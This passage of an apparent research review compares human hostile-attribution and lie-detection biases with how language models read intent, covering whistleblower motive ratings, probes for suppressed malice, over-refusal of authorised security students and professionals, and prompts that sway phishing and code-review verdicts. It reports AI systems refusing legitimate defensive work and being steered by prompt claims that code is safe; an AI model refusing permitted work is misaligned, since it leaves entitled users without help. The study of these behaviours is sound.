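The effect is reliable but small. A randomly chosen aggressive child would have a higher hostile-attribution score than a randomly chosen other child about 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The correlation is about 0.16, so hostile attribution accounts for less than 3% of the variation in aggression. The link was stronger among children in treatment for aggression (effect size 0.48) than in ordinary samples (0.27).

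Results also varied widely between studies, and Verhoef and colleagues tested whether differences in how researchers presented the provocation could explain this.

| How children met the provocation | Studies | Children | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a story themselves | 17 | 6,363 | 0.44 |
| Heard a story | 42 | 10,152 | 0.36 |
| Saw pictures | 6 | 1,340 | 0.25 |
| Heard a story with pictures | 14 | 2,756 | 0.27 |
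| Watched a video | 19 | 3,674 | 0.23 |
| Watched a story played with dolls | 1 | 98 | 0.27 |
| Dealt with a supposed child by computer | 1 | 75 | 0.36 |
| Dealt with a real child | 2 | 57 | 1.33 |

Verhoef and colleagues conclude that the link is stronger in more emotionally involving situations. The encounters with a real child fit that conclusion, but they included only 57 children, and the rest of the table shows little trend. Video should be more involving than print, yet its effect was about half as large.

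Another prediction failed. If children lash out because they think someone meant to hurt them, hostile attribution should be linked mainly to *reactive* aggression (angry retaliation) rather than to planned aggression for gain. But the effect size was 0.36 for reactive aggression and 0.33 for aggression in general, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This was a weak test, because general aggression includes the reactive kind.

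Dodge and colleagues followed 1,299 children in 12 groups from nine countries over four years. The children judged 38.5% of the provocations in the stories to be deliberate and said they would respond aggressively to 9.8%. They predicted an aggressive response after 19.6% of their hostile judgements and 3.7% of their benign ones. Dodge and colleagues present this as a fivefold increase within the same child. However, the two percentages, weighted by how often the children made each judgement, average to the overall 9.8%, so they appear to pool all the children. Part of the increase would then come from aggressive children making more hostile judgements. The model of the within-child relation gave an odds ratio of 1.46, while the pooled percentages imply one above 6.

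The study also tested whether hostile attribution predicted later aggression, controlling for how aggressive the children already were. When the children rated their own aggression, a rise of one standard deviation in hostile attribution was associated with a rise of 0.18 standard deviations in later aggression. When their mothers rated it, the figure was 0.04 and not statistically significant. Children who are willing to call other people mean may also be more willing to admit to fighting, which would produce a link in their own ratings but not in their mothers'.

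Adults show a similar split. Puzzo, Hamid-Saifullah and colleagues (2026), in *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases*, tested 67 people from the general population. Hostile interpretation correlated at 0.36 with self-reported aggression. In a laboratory game, 53 of them chose how loud and how long a blast of unpleasant noise to give a supposed opponent. Hostile interpretation correlated with these choices at 0.15 at most, which was not significant, though with so few people the true correlation could be as high as 0.4. But under strong provocation, people who both read hostility into ambiguous sentences and attended more to angry faces gave the harshest blasts.

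Some studies find no link. In the Brazilian study, children who made hostile attributions at age four were no more aggressive than other children at six or seven. The researchers suggest that most small children assume hostility and grow out of it. *Attributional and attentional bias in children with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits* reports that children with conduct problems but without callous traits made no more hostile attributions than typically developing children.

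### Anger, mistreatment and the missing right answer

Much of the aggression that hostile attribution doesn't explain seems to involve anger. Quan, Wang and colleagues surveyed 600 Chinese students for *Hostile Attribution Bias and Anger Rumination* (2022). Reactive aggression correlated at 0.37 with hostile attribution and at 0.55 with a general tendency to get angry. In a model that included anger and brooding over past anger, the direct path from hostile attribution to aggression was only 0.12, compared with 0.42 for anger. All the answers came from one survey, so the model can't show whether hostile attribution, anger or aggression came first.

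Past mistreatment may also lead people to see hostility in ambiguous acts. *A Systematic Review of the Evidence for Impaired Cognitive Theory of Mind* covers seven studies that asked maltreated children to explain such acts, and only three found a hostile attribution bias. In one sample, difficulties in reading social situations accounted for 33% of the effect of physical abuse on later aggression, although the researchers did not measure the children's intelligence.

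Neither anger nor past mistreatment has an established counterpart in a trained model. A model may have seen many attacks in training, but that is closer to learning that attacks are common than to being mistreated. Zhou's experiment with a fear-related pattern shows that researchers can change when a model raises an alarm by altering its internal activity, but not that such a state arises by itself when an agent works on security.

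A more basic difficulty is that the puddle story doesn't establish whether the child pushed on purpose. A high score therefore shows that one person is more suspicious than another, but not that either is wrong. Children in Zarqa, Jordan, judged 54% of the provocations deliberate, compared with 17% among children in Jinan, China. Without knowing how often children in each city push one another on purpose, we can't tell which group is closer to the truth, or whether both are right about their own schools.

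The same doubt applies to individual children. Dodge and colleagues found that earlier aggression predicted later hostile attribution, and they point out that an aggressive child may provoke others into real hostility. Verhoef and colleagues found a larger effect in aggressive children whom other children rejected (0.61) than in samples selected for aggression alone (0.30). Rejected children may well meet more real hostility. If so, part of the measured bias would be an accurate estimate of the base rate of hostility. Calling a judgement biased in the sense used for agent A requires cases with known answers, which research on lie detection provides.

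### Investigators who expect lies

Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe an early experiment in which observers watched videos of people denying involvement in mock crimes and judged whether each person was lying. Some observers first learned the Reid technique, a method widely taught to American police for spotting guilt in a suspect's speech and behaviour. The trained observers were less accurate but more confident than the untrained ones.

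In *He's guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) then gave the task to 44 investigators from Florida and Ontario, and compared them with 20 trained and 20 untrained students. Each person watched eight suspects deny a crime, four of them guilty and four innocent. Neither training nor experience improved people's ability to tell lies from truth (sensitivity, in signal-detection terms), but both made them more inclined to answer "lie" (a lower criterion). The investigators were also more confident than the students. Meissner and Kassin found the same *investigator bias* when they reviewed earlier studies.

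Accuracy alone would not reveal this bias. Someone who can't spot lies and accuses 70% of suspects at random will accuse 70% of the truthful ones, but will still be right half the time if half the suspects are lying.

The bias could come from a belief that most suspects lie, or from a view that letting a liar go is worse than accusing an innocent person. Participants in the 2002 study knew only that between a quarter and three-quarters of the suspects were lying, so an investigator could reasonably have assumed the higher figure. Kassin and colleagues asked students and police investigators to judge prisoners' confessions, half of them false. The investigators were again more inclined to judge people guilty. When the researchers told a second set of participants that exactly half the confessions were true, the bias disappeared, but accuracy did not improve and confidence did not fall. The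 instruction did not change how bad each kind of error was, so the result suggests that the investigators had overestimated how many people were guilty. They resembled agent A, whose estimate was too high, more than agent B, whose threshold was too low.

In 1991 Levine and McCornack introduced the term *generalized communicative suspicion* for a general tendency to distrust what people say. Masip and colleagues (2005) wrote a questionnaire to measure it in police officers, and experienced officers scored higher than newcomers. That fits the investigator bias, but a questionnaire can't show whether the distrust is excessive, because officers may hear more lies than other people do.

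### Decisions to shoot

Training had a better effect in experiments on shooting. Correll and colleagues (2002) built a video game in which Black and White men appeared holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone. Players had to shoot the armed men and spare the others. They lost 40 points for failing to shoot an armed man and 20 for shooting an unarmed one, and gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one.

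Shooting an unarmed man scored 25 points less than holding fire, and failing to shoot an armed man scored 50 points less than shooting him. By Elkan's rule, players should therefore have shot when the chance of a gun was above one in three, so some readiness to shoot was correct. Players distinguished guns from harmless objects about equally well for Black and White men, yet they set a lower criterion for shooting Black men. The unequal penalties can't justify that difference, because the points, and therefore the best threshold, were the same for every target. Witt and colleagues' simulations imply that the measured criterion, c, doesn't show whether players expected more guns in Black men's hands or needed less evidence before shooting.

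In 2007 Correll and colleagues compared police officers with members of the public and found that the officers were faster and more accurate overall. Both groups took longer over cases that ran against the stereotype, such as an unarmed Black man, but only the public set a lower criterion for shooting Black men. The researchers then had students practise the task, and the results supported their view that training changes the final decision even when the slower responses remain.

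A meta-analysis of 42 studies by Mekawi and Bresin (2015) confirmed a lower threshold for shooting Black targets, but the effect was small (d = 0.19). James, James and Vila (2016) found the opposite pattern when they tested police officers in a realistic simulator with life-size video. The officers were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed White ones, and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects by mistake. They may have been especially careful because they knew researchers were watching, but the result shows that the direction of a bias can depend on the test.

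Feedback is a plausible reason why training helped in the shooting task but not in lie detection. In the game, a player finds out at once whether the man had a gun. An investigator who wrongly decides that a suspect is lying may never find out, and a confession obtained under pressure can seem to confirm the decision. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly.

### Retraining how people read faces

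If hostile attribution causes aggression, reducing it should make people less aggressive. One method uses a series of computer-blended photographs that runs from a happy face to an angry one. The point at which a person switches from answering "happy" to answering "angry" works like a criterion, and the training is meant to move it. After each answer, the program gives feedback that treats some ambiguous faces as happy, including ones the person had called angry.

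Penton-Voak and colleagues (2013) reported that this training reduced anger and aggression, including in young people at high risk of offending. *Reducing Aggressive Children's Hostile Attributions* (2019) describes a test of face training in children referred to clinics for aggression. Their hostile attributions may be harder to change because many of them have had bad experiences with other people.

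AlMoghrabi, Verhoef and colleagues (2024) pooled the evidence in *The Effects of Cognitive Bias Modification on Hostile Interpretation Bias* and found a significant reduction in aggression only when participants reported on themselves. They suspect that these participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. On other measures the effect was small, and it fell to zero when they excluded one study with an exceptionally large effect. They conclude that there is not enough evidence to use the training as a treatment for aggression.

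Broader programmes have done better. Dodge and colleagues cite one that reduced both hostile attribution and aggression in African American boys. They also cite Fast Track, a long programme for children with early conduct problems, in which reduced hostile attribution statistically accounted for part of a later fall in delinquency. But Fast Track also helped parents and taught social skills, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from changing how the children read other people's motives.

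Developers who retrain an AI agent's suspicion scores face a similar measurement problem. The agent could score more accurately on examples like those used in the retraining and still take as many needless actions on a network, so an evaluator has to test its actions as well.

### When threats become rare

A person's idea of a threat can also change without any training. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6% partway through. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The shift persisted even when the researchers warned participants about it or offered them money for consistent answers. The researchers call this *prevalence-induced concept change*.

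Levari and colleagues found the same effect with computer-generated faces that varied in how threatening they looked. When threatening faces became rare, people started to call milder faces threatening. Under signal detection theory, a judge should do the opposite and demand more evidence as the base rate falls. An analyst who behaved like Levari's participants would escalate weaker and weaker alerts as real attacks became rarer.

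The comparison has limits, because a blended colour or an ambiguous face has no true category and the participants lost nothing by making an error. Levari (2022) argued that the effect comes from a general habit of judging each item against the range and frequency of recent ones, and showed that the effect can be eliminated.

In other experiments the shift goes in the opposite direction, and people who search images for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage X-rays, tend to miss a larger share of them as they become rarer. Wanyi Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) traced the difference to feedback. As targets became rare, people widened the category if they got no feedback, but became more reluctant to report a target if they were told after each answer whether they had been right. An evaluator could run the same test on an AI agent that keeps a record of recent cases. The agent would judge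 the same borderline events while attacks are common and again after they have become rare, with and without feedback, and the evaluator would compare its answers.

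## How language models read ambiguous motives and requests

The aggressive boys in Dodge's experiment assumed hostile intent when another boy's motive was unclear. General-purpose language models, which have no security training or role, tend to assume benign intent when they read about other people. Yet some of these models refuse a noticeable share of legitimate security requests, as though the person asking might be an attacker.

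### A whistleblower's motives

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) uses a story from research on people. Dr Schmitt, a physician, bills an insurer for treatment that never happened. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either tells no one or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Readers rate 12 statements about Dr Bauer's reasons on a scale from 1 to 6. The statements cover four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm, such as wanting to humiliate others.

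Wu and Shi gave the story to Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, which answered as 200 invented people for each version. They compared its ratings with those of 867 real people from two earlier samples. In every version, the model rated the wish to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, it also rated self-interest lower and concern for others higher, by roughly a point each. But when he kept quiet, it rated duty and concern for others lower than people did.

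*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) found that people saw more of a wish to harm in Dr Bauer when he reported a colleague's fraud than when he kept quiet, by 0.66 points. The ratings of five language models, including GPT-4o, changed by between −0.38 and +0.49. People apparently noticed that reporting a colleague is also a way of hurting them, and the models mostly gave this little weight. Four Claude models later showed the same pattern.

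Listing possible motives can prompt a reader to consider malice, so Wu and Shi also looked at free answers. They used a story from an earlier study of 201 people, in which Stephan, an insurance employee, learns that colleagues gave customers misleading advice. In one version he keeps quiet, and in the other he reports it. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version. In further runs, the story also mentioned either a grudge against the colleagues or an irrelevant fact about Stephan moving an armchair. The table gives the percentage of answers that named a wish to harm, including revenge.

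| Who answered | Kept quiet | Reported internally | Told the regulator | Told a newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.5 | 11.8 | 9.3 | 16.3 |
| Model, original story | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model, armchair added | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Model, grudge added | 69 | 61 | 55 | 93 |

Wu and Shi cut each completion after its first sentence, which could make the model seem less suspicious simply because its answers contained fewer reasons. The cut doesn't explain the result for the internal reports, where the model's answers and people's answers both included about 1.7 of the four motives on average, but the model's never included a wish to harm. The grudge figures show that the model can infer malice when the story supplies a reason, but no people read that version, and they might have inferred malice just as often.

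### A low estimate or a suppressed one?

A model's answer could contain little about malice because the model estimates that malice is unlikely. The model could also detect malice internally but leave it out of the answer because training discouraged it from accusing people. Outside observers can't tell which happened from the answer alone. Agents A and B posed the same problem, because they raised identical alarms but had different faults.

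To separate the two explanations, Wu and Shi wrote 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differed only in the stated motive. They used these texts to train a probe for each motive, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity just before the model gives its rating. They then put the probe's reading and the model's rating on a common scale, where 0 matches texts that state an opposite motive and 1 matches texts that state the motive itself. Suppression would produce a high probe reading and a low rating.

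The internal reading and the rating for the wish to harm were both low when Dr Bauer went to the compliance office (0.10 and −0.02) or the authorities (0.16 and 0.01). Both were higher when he went to a newspaper (0.53 and 0.46). None of the gaps was statistically significant.

The probe could detect malice when the story contained it. A sentence saying that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt raised the internal reading to at least 0.90, and one that only gave him cause for resentment raised the reading by 0.24 and the model's rating by 0.20. The model's ratings could also differ from its internal readings. When Dr Bauer reported internally, the model rated his concern for others at 0.79, while the internal reading was 0.05. Because the two measures can differ this much, their close match on malice suggests that the model's estimate of malice was low.

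These results don't rule out mild suppression, though much unspoken suspicion looks unlikely. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, the gaps for malice all pointed towards suppression, and those of 0.12 and 0.15 were at least half as large as the effect of the resentment sentence. A probe also detects only one pattern in the model's activity, and the model might represent malice in some other way.

If the model's estimate of malice is too low, telling it to speak more frankly won't correct the estimate. Wu and Shi instead changed the model's internal activity, adding 88% of the average difference in activity between texts about malice and texts about duty. This raised the ratings for a wish to harm to the human average and the ratings for self-interest to about the human level. Ratings for concern for others, already above the human level, rose further.

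The human level may be wrong. Nobody knows why Dr Bauer acted, so if a model sees less malice than people do, the model might be naive or people might be cynical. Both stories concern someone who can expose wrongdoing, which many readers admire. The models' ratings show that they don't begin by suspecting everyone, but a model that is charitable to whistleblowers might still be harsh towards a stranger who copies a database at night. Wu and Shi could examine the internal activity of only one model, so the Claude models may give similar ratings for different reasons.

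Testing language models with the standard questionnaires for people would cover more kinds of provocation, but researchers have mostly used models with these questionnaires for other purposes, such as automating the scoring, as Lyu and colleagues did. *LLMs are Introvert* (2025) describes a test that asks model-driven agents how rejected or disrespected they would feel in an ambiguous situation. This measures reported hurt rather than perceived hostile intent, since someone can feel hurt by an accident.

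How a user tells a story can also affect how a model reads it. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, asked three models from 2025 or earlier about situations with no clear explanation, such as a supervisor who had turned cold. Only 9 of 72 answers left the question open. The models built on the user's interpretation in 13 of 36 first-person accounts, compared with 7 of 36 third-person accounts. One researcher coded all the answers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a user who already suspects someone may well get an answer that agrees with the suspicion.

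### Judging whether someone is lying

Early results on lie detection, where judgments can be checked against the truth, also suggested that language models were charitable. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) found that people judged 59% to 64% of statements to be true, while the models judged 67% to 99% to be true.

The setting can reverse whether a language model tends to judge people truthful or lying. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies with the model gemini-1.5-flash. When people talked about their friends, the model judged 71.7% of them truthful. When people answered questions about whether they had cheated, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, reports that in one of the studies the model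 identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. Those figures give a d' of about 0.21, meaning the model could barely tell lies from truths, and a c of about −0.97, meaning it was strongly biased toward answering "lie".

Instructions can move the criterion just as far. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), Markowitz and Levine had four models judge 700 statements, about half of them lies, using seven theories of deception. The models judged 32.2% of statements truthful when using the theory that liars avoid checkable details, and 88.1% when using the theory that people are honest by default. Accuracy stayed between 50.9% and 58.8% with every theory. Over all the judgements, d' is about 0.24, close to the figure for the cheating interviews, but c is about +0.21. The two sets of judgements came from different models and statements, but in both, the models were poor at telling lies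 from truth and their readiness to accuse varied widely.

Asking a model to reason step by step can change its judgement. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that models leaned towards "truthful" when the prompt was simple. When asked for step-by-step reasoning, smaller models shifted towards "deceptive", while larger ones still leaned towards "truthful".

Better models may not solve the underlying problem. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled results from 3,653 classifiers, most of them trained specifically to detect lies, and found an average accuracy of 74.4%. Large language models did no better than simple statistical methods. Careful manual analysis reaches about 70%, which suggests that a person's words often don't contain enough evidence for much higher accuracy. In that case the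 models, like agent C, have too little evidence to go on, and the setting and instructions influence their judgment. An interrogation, for example, implies that someone already suspects the speaker, and an honest speaker's words may do little to counter that.

### Refusing honest defenders

When a language model refuses to help because its answer could assist an attack, it treats the user as a possible attacker. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the students had permission to do this work, so every refusal was a false alarm. Among the three models tested, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

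The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of those that didn't. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack, 34.3% of requests about analysing malicious software, and none of the requests about analysing logs.

Individual words explain only part of this. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only whether a request contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, while one given a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have responded to a request's overall resemblance to dangerous ones, which a student would find harder to avoid than a few words.

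The true refusal rates are probably lower than reported. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals with a program that searched for phrases such as "could be used for" and "potentially malicious", but a helpful explanation of a suspicious file could contain either phrase. In a check of 200 responses, the program counted 50% as refusals and human readers counted 35%. If the miscounted answers were mostly about malicious software and attacks, the program would also have exaggerated the effect of attack vocabulary.

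A real refusal doesn't show that the model thinks the user is probably an attacker, either. Suppose helping an attacker does 20 times as much harm as refusing an honest student. To minimize expected harm, the model should refuse whenever the chance that the user is an attacker is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. It could therefore believe that 19 out of 20 such users are honest and still refuse them all. It might also refuse without estimating intent, because its developers trained it to withhold certain information from everyone. Because the sample contained no attackers, the refusal rates can't measure how well the models would tell attackers from defenders.

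### Does a justification look like a trick?

The models refused requests more often when students said they were on the "blue team" or that their work was authorised (21.8%) than when they made no such claim (11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to treat a justification as a trick, because attackers often pretend to be security researchers. That inference could be sound, since anyone can type the claim, and if attackers make it more often than honest users do, a request that includes it is more likely to be an attack.

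A simpler explanation is that students justified themselves mainly when their requests already looked dangerous. To test this, Campbell and colleagues had a language model remove the claims from the requests and keep the technical content. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, closing about four-fifths of the gap, so at first sight most of the effect came from the claims.

But the rewriting may have changed more than the claim. In the published example, a student wants a program that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, for a "competition try-out" and to train "our cyber athletes". The rewritten version still mentions a cybersecurity challenge, but its wording is smoother and its stated purpose is to enhance "our skills". The researchers didn't rewrite a comparison set with the claims left in, so rewriting alone might have reduced refusals. They also describe the procedure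 as rephrasing refused prompts. If they resubmitted only those, chance could have lowered the refusal rate but not raised it, because a model's answers vary between attempts and the requests it had already answered weren't submitted again.

The definition of a claim was also loose. The list of phrases included "pentest", which means an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses, and "defender", also the name of Microsoft's antivirus program. A request to switch off Microsoft Defender could therefore have counted as a claim of authorisation, and a model might refuse it simply because it would turn off antivirus protection.

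The samples are also small. The published rates imply that only about 135 requests contained a claim, so the rewriting prevented about 11 refusals. Requests with both a claim and attack vocabulary had the highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, but there were only about ten of them. The models may have mistaken justifications for tricks, but the experiment is weak evidence of this. A better test would add the same claim to half of a random set of requests and an unrelated sentence of the same length to the other half.

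### Newer models and vetted users

In later tests, reported in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) found that eight newer models refused between 3% and 100% of requests involving harmless practice systems, largely because of how the requests looked. In one example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code refused a user who claimed to be a Wikipedia security engineer, because it could not verify that Wikipedia had authorised the test. A single refusal isn't enough to tell whether the claim made Claude Code more or less likely to refuse.

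Biology shows a similar spread. In *RefusalBench*, Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic gave 19 models the same research prompts in May 2026, and refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. These differences must come from the models and their developers' rules, since the prompts did not vary. The benchmark also includes prompts that a model should refuse, which the student competition lacked, and three models failed to refuse them.

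A wrong refusal can do damage during an attack. After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, asked its usual cloud model to help with the investigation, and the model refused. According to *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), switching to an open model, GLM-5.2, delayed the company's response. Bianco works for a security vendor and argues for models that defenders control.

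Developers have begun to check users outside the conversation. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian article on the growing number of refusals, describes programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI that verify security professionals so that the models refuse them less often. Verification lowers the share of attackers among the people asking, so a model can help with more requests at the same threshold. Professionals told the outlet that the models are still inconsistent, and that the same request might get a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

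*Same Request, Different Outcome*, from the security company Irregular, criticises policies that depend on what users say they intend, and proposes that models rely less on intent and judge the content of the request. Honest users would then not have to prove their motives, but an attacker could still split a harmful task into several innocent-looking requests.

### Why the same model can do both

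GPT-4o rated the whistleblower as less hostile than people did, but it also refused about a tenth of the students' requests. The contrast between these results therefore isn't just a difference between older and newer models.

A model that wrongly trusts a user may help with a crime, while wrongly trusting Dr Bauer, who is fictional, harms no one. As the calculation with the 4.8% threshold shows, a model could assign both the same low probability of malice and still refuse the user. Developers also train models directly to refuse dangerous requests, but have little reason to train them to suspect characters in stories. In *Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that" Incident*, simeon_c (2026) conjectures that refusal training makes models "paranoid" about anything near a forbidden topic. The post supports this with one incident. Campbell and colleagues' results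 would look much the same if the models had learned a cautious rule without forming any belief about the user.

Stories and requests also differ in how much evidence of malice they contain. The original whistleblower stories give no reason to suspect malice, whereas a question about how an exploit works resembles what an attacker would ask. Gemma rarely mentioned malice until the story included a grudge, and then it did so in most of its answers. The model in the cheating studies trusted people who talked about their friends and distrusted people under questioning. Perhaps many models assume good intent by default and change their verdict sharply when the text suggests hostility. This remains a guess, because no experiment has yet compared how one model interprets the same act in a story and in a user's request. If it is right, a model's charitable reading of whistleblowers will be a poor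 guide to how it triages alerts, because a detector has already flagged every alert as suspicious.

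## What changes when a model is told its job is security

Companies usually give a language model its job in a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each email or alert. A prompt that makes the model a security guard could inflate its estimates of hostility, as with agent A, or lower its threshold for raising an alarm, as with agent B. Most experiments record only the model's final decisions, so they show how much its alarms change more clearly than they show why.

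### One inbox, ten sets of instructions

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models as email agents that decide on their own whether to follow or block the link in a message. The models were fast and inexpensive, the kind a company might run on every email, such as GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each judged the same 2,000 emails under ten system prompts, for 220,000 judgements in total. Half the emails were phishing. Their links came from public lists of real attacks, but a language model wrote the text around them. The legitimate emails were also synthetic. They never used urgent language or asked for a password, so they were probably easier to recognise as legitimate than much real mail.

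Six of the prompts range from cautious to permissive. The table gives their results averaged over the 11 models, with d' and c calculated from those averages.

| Prompt | Phishing let through | Legitimate mail blocked | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% | 1.30 | −0.83 |
| Balanced | 30% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Trusting of colleagues | 37% | 32% | 0.80 | +0.07 |
| Helpful | 40% | 36% | 0.61 | +0.05 |
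| Minimal | 43% | 23% | 0.92 | +0.28 |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% | 0.52 | +0.38 |

The security-first prompt lowers c by 1.11 and raises d' by 0.38 compared with the minimal prompt, which only asks whether the user should click. Its main effect is therefore to make the models more likely to block.

Even the smaller change in d' may not reflect better discrimination, because averaging hit and false-alarm rates across models with different criteria lowers d'. Suppose two models each have a d' of 2, but one has a criterion of −1 and the other +1. Their hit rates average 74% and their false-alarm rates 26%, which gives a d' of only 1.28. A prompt that brings the models' criteria closer together will therefore seem to improve discrimination even if no single model has improved.

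Whether blocking 57% of legitimate mail is a mistake depends on how much harm a successful attack does compared with a blocked legitimate message. If one email in 100 is phishing, the security-first prompt would stop between three and four more attacks per 1,000 emails than the minimal prompt, but block about 337 more legitimate messages. That is worthwhile if a successful attack does at least 94 times as much harm as a blocked message. A stolen password could easily do that much harm, although people who lose more than half their legitimate mail will probably switch the agent off.

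Some models' results changed much more between prompts than the averages did. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of phishing with the security-first prompt and 97% with the efficiency-first prompt, which describes a busy boss and discourages "excessive verification".

### The job title and the instructions that come with it

The security-first prompt also includes an instruction to "err on the side of caution", so the false alarms could come from that instruction rather than the role. Another of Litvak's prompts also calls the model an email security assistant, but includes an instruction to check whether the link leads to the sender's own web domain. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of phishing and blocked only 3.8% of legitimate mail, compared with about 83% of legitimate mail under the security-first prompt. A security role therefore doesn't always produce a high rate of false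 alarms. Litvak didn't test the role without further instructions, so the effect of the role alone is unknown.

The domain check gave GPT-4o-mini a d' of 3.30, far above any value in the table, but much of that came from the check happening to suit the benchmark. In 98.4% of the legitimate test emails, the link matched the sender's domain. Real colleagues often send links to other domains, for shared documents or video meetings. Litvak wrote another 100 legitimate emails of this kind, and GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them, while Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89%.

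A stricter version of the domain check includes an instruction to block whenever uncertain and the sentence "A missed phishing email is worse than a false positive." With this prompt, Grok 4.1 Fast caught 96.7% of phishing and blocked 5.0% of legitimate mail, while DeepSeek v3.2 caught 99.8% and blocked 89.7%. If half of all mail is phishing, working backwards from these rates with the formula for the best criterion shows that Grok behaved as if a miss were 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm, and DeepSeek as if it were 28 times as bad. Both ratios are consistent with the prompt, which doesn't specify how much worse a miss is.

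Part of that gap existed before the instruction about costs was added. With the plain domain check, DeepSeek blocked 25.1% of legitimate mail and Grok 1.1%. Averaged over the six prompts in the table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 96.9% of phishing and blocked 70.2% of legitimate mail, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 57.5% and blocked 9.8%. Their d' values are close (1.34 and 1.48), but their criteria are far apart (−1.20 and +0.55). A prompt that makes one model suitably careful could make another useless, so a company has to test the prompt and model together.

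Adding more security language doesn't always make a model more suspicious either. Gemini 3 Flash caught 52.8% of phishing emails when the system prompt and the request accompanying each email were both neutral. It caught 98.5% with a security-minded system prompt, but 85.7% when the request also mentioned security. Litvak gives no false-alarm rates for this comparison, so it's unclear whether the second mention made the model less ready to block emails or better at telling phishing from legitimate ones.

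Some models with a security job dismiss too many alerts. In Canale's simulation, the triage model closed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included part of an attack. The job in triage is largely to clear false alarms, which may encourage a model to close alerts, whereas the job in Litvak's security-first prompt is to protect the user.

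### Naming the cost of an error

Studies of code review separate the two errors more clearly. In these studies, the model looks for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. Most are honest mistakes, so flagging one doesn't imply hostile intent, but the reviewer still has to balance misses against false alarms.

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the role of security reviewer and changed only the text that introduced the code. Their main test used 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and 435 harmless counterparts. Warning the models that failing to spot vulnerable code could lead to a damaging breach lowered the share of vulnerabilities they caught by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, compared with a neutral introduction. Telling them that recognising safe code avoids delays from false alarms lowered it by 25.4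 points.

Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate security review with the harm of a missed flaw, so the warning adds no information. The models could have caught more flaws, because asking them to look for violations of coding guidelines raised detection by 16.1 points. If the explanation is right, the reviewer role already implies a low alarm threshold, and developers who want fewer false alarms should tell the model what harm a false alarm does. They would also have to check how this affects the number of missed flaws.

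Across all the introductions the study compared, false alarms rose and fell almost exactly as much as detections did, with a slope of 0.994. Shahriar and colleagues compare this to a volume knob that makes a model more or less willing to call code vulnerable. However, half of the code in the test was vulnerable, and only 49% to 55% of the code the models flagged was, so they were flagging vulnerable and harmless code at nearly the same rate. A model that can't tell the two apart will always show a slope of about 1, so this result can't establish whether an introduction would make a model that was good at the task worse at distinguishing them.

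*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports an even more extreme case. The study gave six models 247 files with known vulnerabilities and 250 repaired files. With a neutral prompt, GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files and 96.8% of the repaired ones, a d' of about 0.06. When the prompt asserted that the code was free of the relevant type of flaw, it flagged 3.6% and 2.0%. Its criterion moved from −1.88 to +1.93, although it could hardly tell the files apart in either condition. The newer Claude Opus 4.5's flag rates fell much less, from 95.7% to 88.8% for vulnerable files and from 88.0% to 71.2% for repaired ones.

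Some of the alarms over repaired files may have been correct, because half the files were over 700 lines long and could have contained other flaws. But many of the apparent hits were also wrong. Alexopoulos and colleagues read the reasons the models gave for flagging vulnerable files under the neutral prompt. For every model except Opus 4.5, most of those reasons were unrelated to the known vulnerability.

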